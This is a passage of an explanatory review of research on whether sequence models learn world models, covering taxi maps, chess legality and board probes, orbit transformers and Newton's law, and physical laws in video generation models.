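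Errors arise because the directions overlap. The model has more than 4,500 of them, and 90% of their variation lies in 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions. The current intersection normally has by far the strongest signal. If that signal is weak and there is enough noise, another intersection's signal can become the strongest, and the model favours moves that are legal at that intersection.

The routes used for the reconstructed map make this more likely, because their destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The signal was especially weak when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had 20 or more to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of those on ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the map test.

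Many of these confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Using the inductive bias probe, a later method that trains a model on new tasks, Vafa's group also found that sequence models tend to group states by their legal next moves.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, the activations represented the correct intersection after both histories, even though 94 pairs failed the test. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Much of the low score therefore comes from errors later in the route rather than from a failure to represent that two histories have reached the same place.

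Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, but the researchers had to supply the correct position, and the score was still well below 1. The original tests correctly showed that the directions could be unreliable, but they were less accurate as a description of what the random-walk model contains.

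In the models trained on efficient routes, the same method identified only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy for the shortest-path model, and 17.1% for the model with traffic. The 91% and 92% in the table are averages over moments in rides, so they can be high even if many intersections are hard to identify. The claim that a faithful map is missing still looks right for these models, even though they were the ones that found the shortest routes.

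The variety of the training routes probably explains much of this difference, because random walks include turns that no efficient driver would take and what happens after them. The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and had about 39 times as much data, but neither its size nor the amount of data is enough to explain the difference. A much smaller random-walk model also had an accurate map, and the model with traffic did no better on compression than the shortest-path model despite having 14 times as much data.

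Changing the training objective has helped less. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict up to eight moves ahead on shortest paths, and rewarded predictions that stayed close to the model's own later activations. The best version raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, it completed 73.3% of routes, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training.

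### Soundness and an adversary in chess

The compression and distinction tests depend on a chosen threshold, such as 1%, for what a model accepts. Soundness requires no such threshold. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a history s, and let m(s) be the move the model makes. The model is sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal history s that has a legal continuation.

Soundness concerns only a model's behaviour. The always-east model is sound in the six-intersection city, although it has no map. A sound model also does not have to produce every legal move. Theorists have shown that it is impossible in general to learn, from examples alone, a model that produces all the legal sequences and no others, while soundness is achievable in principle.

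One illegal move disproves soundness, so the practical problem is finding one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and built an adversary to play against them. They used four training methods on each of six sets of games, three random and three played by people or chess engines. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the large datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

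The adversary plays White and always moves legally. For each move a that it could make after a history s, it looks up the model's probabilities for Black's replies and finds the most probable illegal one. It then plays the move for which that probability is highest:

a* = argmax over a in W(s) of [ max over b not in W(sa) of M(b | sa) ].

Here M(b | sa) is the probability the model assigns to the reply b after the history s and the move a. The adversary succeeds if the model's top choice is ever illegal or if the model predicts the end of the game too early.

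None of the 24 models was sound, and the adversary succeeded in nearly every game against most of them. The model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess held up much better, until the games began with unfamiliar random moves:

| Opening | Success of random legal moves | Success of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
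| 20 unfamiliar moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 unfamiliar moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 unfamiliar moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The table gives percentages of games, and small error rates per move add up over a game. The Lichess model made legal moves 99.85% of the time in ordinary games. If its errors were independent, about 5% of games in which it made 35 moves would contain an illegal one. The adversary caused illegal moves in a far larger share of games, and so did even random play after unfamiliar openings. The familiar openings had only 10 moves, so the openings in the table differ in length as well as familiarity, but the success rate also rises among the unfamiliar openings alone.

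Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the Lichess model appears sound because it has learned to choose good moves, which keep the game close to its training games. This would explain why training on human games seems to help in chess, whereas the best taxi model was trained on random routes.

Some of the adversary's successes are weak evidence about whether a model has learned the rules for moving pieces. The adversary succeeded 97.2% of the time against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, but about half of these successes were wrongly predicted endings. Many models also broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A model that updated a board in the same way at every move would not have this weakness, but breaking down in long games is a different fault from misjudging how a bishop moves.

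### Do chess models use the board that a probe finds?

A linear probe could recover most of the board from these models, but Balogh and Jelasity argue that the recovered board has little causal role in the choice of moves. They give four reasons:

- An adversary that tried to make the probe misread the board forced few errors in the strongest models. Against the Lichess model after 20 unfamiliar moves, it succeeded in 8% of games, compared with 66.7% for the main adversary.
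- Training a model and its probe together made the probe almost perfect but hardly improved soundness.
- The gradients of the probe's error and the model's prediction error were nearly at right angles. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase an error fastest.
- When the probe-based adversary did force an illegal move, that move was seldom legal on the board the probe reported. For models trained on the large datasets, it was legal there in only 2% to 19% of cases.

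All four depend on a probe that reads the last layer, where a causal role is hardest to find. In Othello, edits to the model's internal board worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found the same pattern in chess. Karvonen trained models on 16 million Lichess games, found a piece that the model was about to move, and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations. He then tested whether the model's new moves would be legal if the piece were gone.

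Without an edit, an eight-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board 41.0% of the time, mostly because it kept trying to move the missing piece. Editing one layer gave these results:

| Edited layer | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

An experimenter who had edited only the last layer would have concluded that the board does not matter. Editing several layers raised the figure from 40.5% to 92.0% in a 16-layer model.

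The edit did more than stop the model from moving one piece. It also led the model to make moves that were legal only because that piece had gone, such as moving a queen to the square the piece had occupied. These made up at least 6.6% of the 16-layer model's moves after the edit, since only 85.4% were legal on the original board. The edits were imperfect, though, and also made other pieces less distinct in the probe's output.

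The right angles between the gradients are weak evidence too. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the last layer. The average cosines that Balogh and Jelasity measured were between 0 and 0.034, about as small as those of unrelated directions. A model that relied heavily on its board could give the same result if it read the board in a middle layer and wrote its chosen move along new directions.

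Training the probe and the model together made the board easier to read at the end of the model without making the moves more reliable, but earlier layers may still use the board. The observation about illegal moves is harder to dismiss. If a model misread the board and then applied the rules correctly, its illegal moves would be legal on the misread board. The models may often have the right board and apply the rules badly. But Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe to recover the true board, so its output may be more accurate than the board the model used earlier on.

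The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the board represented in the last layer has little effect on the next move. Karvonen's models read games one character at a time and differ from the 24 models in other ways, so results from them can't settle what happens in the middle layers of the 24. Repeating the edits in those layers would settle it.

### Tracking the exact state of a chess game

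A model can make an illegal move because it tracks the position incorrectly or because it misapplies the rules to a correct position. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tests position tracking separately by training models to report the position. After every move, a model has to give 75 labels covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures, and two move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if every label is right.

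The training data are 10 million human games. The three test sets are 10,000 human games, 10,000 games of random legal moves, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. Counting both players' moves, the full random games average 328 moves and the human games average 69. Every move in the random games also occurs in the training data, so only the positions and the order of moves are unfamiliar.

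Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The table shows the percentage of exact predictions, with the range for the three recurrent networks:

| Approximate size (layers) | Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (1) | Transformer | 26.7 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| | Recurrent | 41.2–52.0 | 19.4–26.5 | 4.1–5.7 |
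| 8 million (2) | Transformer | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| | Recurrent | 96.6–99.1 | 74.7–88.4 | 33.2–36.2 |
| 18 million (4) | Transformer | 99.86 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
| | Recurrent | 99.85–99.94 | 94.4–98.1 | 56.9–70.9 |
| 40 million (6) | Transformer | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| | Recurrent | 99.95–99.99 | 96.6–99.0 | 61.2–81.1 |

At the two smaller sizes, the recurrent networks perform much better. This fits the argument about a transformer's fixed depth in Othello, but the networks gained width and layers together, so the results cannot separate the effects of each. Limiting how the numbers in SLiCE's memory could affect one another lowered its accuracy on the shortened random games by 5 to 22 percentage points, but it also made the network smaller.

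With six layers, the transformer had caught up on human games and outperformed SLiCE on the shortened random games, so a transformer can track dozens of chess moves with far fewer layers than moves. All four of the largest networks were at least 99.9% accurate on move sequences that were not in the training data, so memorization does not explain the high scores on human games.

Testing on human games alone would have missed many of the largest networks' errors. Their error rates were 1% to 3.4% on the shortened random games, compared with 0.05% or less on human games. The largest transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without a single error, but only 76.6% of the shortened random ones. Its way of updating the board still works in games very different from human play, but less reliably.

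The scores on full random games are harder to interpret because many of the errors are in the counters. Gated DeltaNet, the weakest of the largest networks by exact score, got all 64 squares right 87.4% of the time but both counters right only 65.9% of the time. On the squares alone, Mamba-3 reached 92.1%, SLiCE 85.0% and the transformer 81.3%, so all three recurrent networks beat the transformer. After 500 moves, none of the four made an exact prediction, although they still got 93% to 97% of the individual labels right. Human games rarely last that long, so the networks had little chance to learn such high move numbers.

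## Planetary orbits and Newton's law of gravitation

A network that tracks a chess game has the information needed for other tasks, such as counting the pieces on the board. The tests of city maps and chess positions don't check whether the network would use that information to learn such a task. In 2025, researchers tested this kind of reuse with planetary orbits. Their transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but when they trained it further on examples of the gravitational force, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. Later studies attributed this to the way the transformer received its data, and one attributed it to the test.

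### Ellipses and forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These laws are enough to predict where a planet will be. Because the sun's position is known, three past positions of the planet determine the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation. The area swept between two of those positions determines how far the planet will travel in the next interval of the same length.

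Isaac Newton's method does not need the curve. A sun of mass M attracts a planet of mass m at distance r with a force of

F = GMm / r²,

where G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration towards the sun, GM / r². If p₁ and p₂ are the planet's last two positions, measured from the sun and separated by a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

p₃ ≈ 2p₂ − p₁ − GM Δt² p₂ / r³,

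where r is the planet's distance from the sun at p₂. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun.

For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where GM = 1, two successive positions 0.2 time units apart are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). The formula gives 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980 for the first coordinate of the next position and 0.199 for the second. Both are correct to three decimal places.

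Kepler's laws and Newton's law of gravitation predict the same orbit for a single planet. Newton's law also covers situations that Kepler's laws do not, such as planets that noticeably attract each other, and it gives the force. A network trained only on positions could learn either method.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed testing what a network has learned by looking at how it extends a small amount of data on a new task. They call the method an inductive bias probe. For an environment with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

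1. Invent a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the network's existing weights.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat the procedure for 100 sets of random labels.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because the examples cannot determine the label of a state that is missing from them. It measures whether the predictions depend on the state alone. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning. Averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs, the two scores are

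R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high when inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high when inputs in different states get different predictions.

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and can move right, move left or stay. Here are the predictions of four fine-tuned copies for three sequences of moves:

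| Copy | Right, right, left (position 2) | Right, stay, stay (position 2) | Right, right, stay (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences that end at position 2 get the same prediction from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing each of them with the sequence that ends at position 3 gives eight comparisons across the four copies. The predictions match in five of these, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

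A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of about 0.5, because random labels give two different states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

The scores do not depend on how a network encodes the state, so the choice of labels that made the results of the first linear probes of Othello-GPT misleading cannot affect them. But fine-tuning changes the network the researcher wants to measure.

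### Results on lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer and two newer recurrent networks, Mamba and Mamba-2. All of them scored well on lines with only a few positions, but their scores fell as the lines grew longer. With five positions, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.483 and a D-IB of 0.677, compared with 0.782 and 0.921 for the LSTM. Both networks' top choices were always legal moves.

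In Othello, the top choices were legal at least 99% of the time. The table compares networks pretrained on Othello games with networks that began fine-tuning from random weights:

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
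| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB. In the other networks, it raised R-IB but lowered D-IB somewhat. The untrained RNN's D-IB of 0.990 does not indicate skill. Its low R-IB shows that its answers were scattered, and scattered answers also differ between states.

These scores may be compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to choose moves, because random labels are a severe test of such an encoding. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its D-IB even if it represents every board perfectly. The test also covers only the first ten moves, because Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that reach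 the same board by playing the same moves in different orders. They did this so that a network could not score well just by checking whether two games contained the same moves.

#### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues then looked at which states the networks confused. The pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. All five networks showed this gap in Othello and on the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba models to output whole boards, many of the boards were wrong but had the same legal moves as the correct board.

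This suggests that pretraining leads a network to keep only the information about the board that it needs to find the legal moves. However, boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways, which could account for part of the gap. On the five-position line, two positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 steps for other pairs.

#### Probe scores and new tasks

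Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores are better at learning new tasks about the board. They trained each network to judge which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black was ahead along the edges. They correlated the results with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB).

The reported correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97, but they are given without their signs. Recalculating the correlation for accuracy on the edge task from the published scores gives −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. Much of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest ratio, with a D-IB of 0.990, and was the least accurate on that task. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.43. The published scores therefore do not support the claimed link.

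Pretraining improved the accuracy of every network on all three tasks, and raised the transformer's score on the majority task from 75.4% to 95.6%. The transformer had learned something useful about the discs even though its probe scores had not improved.

### A transformer trained on orbits

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one star and up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU (1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the sun) and treated the bins like words. This produced 20 billion tokens of training data. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position.

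On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 means perfect prediction. Compared with a baseline that predicted no movement, the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

The state of an orbit is continuous, so the researchers adapted the probe. They described the state of a planet and its star with six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity and two for the masses. They made 100 small datasets, each labeled with a different weighted sum of these numbers. They then fine-tuned the transformer on these datasets and compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. If the transformer generalized from the state, it would give similar predictions for pairs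 of inputs whenever the oracle did. The two matched poorly, and the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the recorded points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, while an oracle that copied the answer from the most similar known states did well.

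Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five formulas, in which m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
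| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The search found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The table is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five other laws. All five samples are random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so the network did not change between them. Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. With masses in units of the sun's mass, as in the simulations, the second formula equals 0.54 for every planet. A search that finds no good short formula can return a different bad one each time.

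### Can an orbit reveal the planet's mass?

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its acceleration is not. Two planets whose masses differ by a factor of 10,000 can therefore follow almost the same orbit, while the forces on them differ by the same factor. A network given only positions might fail to predict the force because the force cannot be determined from positions alone.

The planet's mass can affect the positions by adding slightly to the relative acceleration of planet and star, which is G(M + m) / r². In Vafa and colleagues' main dataset, planets had between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the sun's mass, and stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass. The planet's share of the total was therefore at most about 0.2%, and the network could not distinguish its effect from that of a slightly heavier star.

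The planet also makes the star circle their common centre of mass, at a distance of about rm/M. Jupiter moves the sun by about 0.005 AU, roughly a third of a bin. In the simulated data, a planet of middling mass 21 AU from a typical star would move it by less than 1% of a bin. Only a heavy planet on a wide orbit around a light star would move it by several bins. The simulations also left out the planets' pull on one another, which could have given another clue to their masses. For most planets, then, the training data could not reveal the mass.

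The objection is strongest against the test of force strength. The researchers kept the masses in that test and included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Fr² is constant within an orbit, so one label is enough to determine it. But the oracle had an unfair advantage because it received both masses with every input, while the transformer had to store this constant in its weights for each of 1,000 test orbits.

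The objection does not explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system. There, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. This removed the effect of the masses, so the transformer needed only the direction of the sun and the relative distance to predict the forces.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, measured from their common centre. The heavier body stays closer to the centre, so the two distances give the ratio of the masses. The speed of the orbit gives their sum, so both masses can in principle be recovered. The probe results were still poor, and the formula for the force was m₁ / e^r, which omits the second mass and falls off exponentially with distance rather than as 1/r². Missing information weakens one part of the original evidence, but the model fails even when that information is available.

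Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Under Newton's law, the force F multiplied by the square of the planet's distance r from its sun is constant along the orbit. In one prompt, the force was 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet was at (−26.06, −7.01), so Fr² is about 0.0212. Dividing this by r² at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), gives a force of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. A model that recognised this pattern could have filled in every missing value, but most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are much stronger.

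### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the transformer had encoded the force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, then compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on frozen activations, which leaves the network unchanged:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
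|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The planet's speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the activations after full fine-tuning. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun repelled the planet.

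This is a serious problem for the inductive bias probe, because a network that learns a new task badly may still have contained the relevant quantity beforehand. However, the comparison was uneven, because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, while the linear probe was trained on 10,000 varied orbits like those in the pretraining data. Some of the damage may come from the narrow fine-tuning data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

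Internò and colleagues also claim to have recovered the inverse-square law. Their best formula contains the term 0.1/r², but that term includes neither mass, and the formula adds a sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. In a simpler formula from the same search, 1 / (1/r + 1.16), gravity increases with distance. The linear probe was weak for Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4. The probe shows that much of the force is readable, but the researchers did not edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted positions would change.

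*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from frozen networks of similar size. Linear probes trained to read the acceleration from four versions of the transformer had normalized errors between 0.987 and 0.994, where always predicting zero would score 1. These networks had learned from 100,000 orbits, a hundredth as many as the original, and most used different coordinates or extra training objectives. Both findings could be right if the force becomes readable only after training on much more data.

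Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force labels for each of 16 orbits. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The direction of the force does not depend on the masses. The cosine averaged 0.337 for the plain next-token transformer and 0.544 for a version that predicted movement relative to the star and learned how its activations should change as the planet moved. These figures come from a single pretraining run per version, and the stars in the test were far heavier than any in pretraining.

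The version that learned forces best had more than twice the error on future positions of another version, which computed its predictions partly from the distances and relative motion of the bodies. A model that predicts positions more accurately therefore does not necessarily learn forces more easily.

### Bins, coordinates and noise

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in the design of the original transformer. They changed how the network receives positions, how it learns to handle its own errors, and how far back it can look.

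The original 7,000 bins per coordinate started out as 7,000 unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues searched the trained network's token vectors for a direction that matched the true coordinate, and found one with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit drawn from these vectors appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, the quality of this map followed the formula

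1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. At the scale of the original experiment, adding data helped less and less, while reducing the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

Liu and colleagues measured the map in the token vectors, where processing begins, and later layers can improve on it. They therefore go too far in calling a poor map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that a network without accurate positions can't calculate distances. The original transformer must have located planets accurately somewhere, because its predictions were accurate to within a small fraction of the orbit.

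Another way to avoid the problem is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this but found that bins worked better. With this approach, small errors can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away, because a network forecasting many steps ahead feeds each prediction back in as input. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks using coordinates beat networks using bins at every amount of training data.

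### Two positions or a hundred

The third change, shortening the context, produced Newton's method after better coordinates alone had failed to. The method needs only the last two positions, but the original transformer could look back over about a thousand tokens. Liu and colleagues varied the context length and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One set was the strength and components of the force. The other described the ellipse by its two half-axes and a vector along its long axis.

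| Positions in context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, as the context grew, the force became harder to read from the networks and the ellipse became easier to read. Liu and colleagues describe the networks with short contexts as Newtonian and those with long contexts as Keplerian.

The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions. When a network estimates the planet's speed from two positions, an error in either one directly distorts the estimate, whereas errors in a hundred positions partly cancel when the network fits a curve to them. Training a network to forecast well can therefore lead it to fit an ellipse instead of computing the force whenever a long history is available.

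It is also debatable whether learning the ellipse would count as a failure in the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time, and ignored the pull between planets. A network that continued ellipses would therefore have learned the rule that produced its training data. It would not have learned the gravitational force, but the training task did not require it.

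### Does a short context lead to the law?

The short context made the force the easiest thing to compute. Liu and colleagues fixed GM at 1, kept the sun at the origin and used a single time interval. In the formula p₃ ≈ 2p₂ − p₁ − GM Δt² p₂ / r³, the first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the only hard part for the network is the last term, which is the force on a planet of unit mass multiplied by the constant Δt².

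The same formula shows that the force is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, two from the input and one from the output. A linear probe might therefore recover the force from any accurate two-position network whose activations contain all three. A quantity so easy to compute from the input and output together would be weak evidence of a world model under the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed.

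This argument has limits. With GM known, two positions and the time between them also determine the whole ellipse, so a two-position network could in principle use Kepler's method, but computing the force was easier. The formula is also inaccurate when a planet passes close to the sun and travels far in one interval, which is where the force is largest. An R² of 0.999 therefore suggests that the network computes the force more directly than the argument requires.

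The best description is that the researchers supplied Newton's assumption that the future depends only on the present position and velocity, and the network learned his gravitational force for a single sun. It did not have to learn how gravity depends on mass, because the mass never changed. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not use interventions to test whether the network uses the force it encodes.

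A stronger test would give each system a sun of a different mass. Two positions would then no longer determine the next one. A network that had learned the general law could still calculate the planet's acceleration from three positions, infer the sun's mass, and predict the motion at distances outside its training range. A second sun would make the test harder still, because the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse and the network would have to add two forces.

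## Physical laws in video prediction models

Unlike the orbit networks, which received each planet's coordinates, a video model receives only pixels, so it has to work out where objects are and how they are moving before it can apply a law of motion. Current models produce convincing footage of falling, pouring and colliding objects. In controlled tests, though, their predictions often match familiar clips more closely than they match what should happen in the scene, and the best evidence that they learn physics comes from simple scenes.

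### How a video model learns

Many video generators are diffusion models. In a common version, training mixes a clip x with random noise ε to give (1 − σ)x + σε, where σ runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to recover the clip from this mixture. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If training leaves the opening frames clean, the network learns to continue them.

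Kang, Yue and colleagues describe what a law would add in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Let z_t be the physical state at frame t, I_t the picture, and δ the time between frames. Then

z_{t+1} ≈ z_t + δF(z_t) and I_t = R(z_t),

where F is the law of motion and R draws the scene. For a ball rolling at constant speed, z contains the position and velocity, and F changes only the position. Training rewards accurate frames, whether the network gets them by computing F or by adapting similar clips.

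Realistic footage doesn't show whether a model has learned physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video simply because the text prompt described it falling. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Runway Gen 3 video that should have shown water putting out a burning match. Instead, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it, although every frame looked realistic.

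They also showed a language model that can watch video pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right only 55.6% of the time for OpenAI's Sora, which is close to chance. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score of the eight models, partly because the scoring penalised its cuts and camera movements. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation, but a sample of eight models is too small to detect anything but a strong one.

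### Balls that obey known laws

Kang and colleagues made their own videos with a simulator, so they knew the physical law behind every clip. In one set a ball moved at constant speed, in another two balls collided without losing energy, and in a third a ball moving sideways fell under gravity. They trained new models on each set, so other footage could not influence the results. Each model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of the clip. Software then measured the speeds in the generated frames.

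The predictions were nearly perfect within the range of speeds and sizes used in training. For constant motion, a model with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 when the software measured the simulator's own videos. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better.

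The models coped much better with new combinations of familiar objects. These scenes contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and collided. There are 70 such combinations, and the researchers kept ten for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible:

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Model's weights | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
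|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

The amount of data grew along with the variety, but results on familiar combinations hardly changed, so variety probably made most of the difference. But this measure is less strict than speed error. A ball that bounced at slightly the wrong speed could still look plausible, so part of the contrast with the poor results outside the training range may come from the difference in scoring.

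### Copying a similar case

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on videos of slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast balls, with speeds from 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it also handled untrained pairs of speeds well if trained pairs surrounded them, but badly if they lay outside the trained region. The model behaved like the nearest-record program from the falling-stone example when the gap was wide, and more like the straight-line program when it was narrow.

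The researchers then trained models on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on slower balls. A model that had seen only balls moving right made the slow balls move right, but too fast. A model whose training data included mirror-image clips sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, which breaks the law of inertia. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated a leftward clip as the closest match. By velocity alone, however, a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The reversal is therefore clearer evidence that the model had not learned the law than that it copied the nearest case, unless similarity in the model depends on something other than velocity alone.

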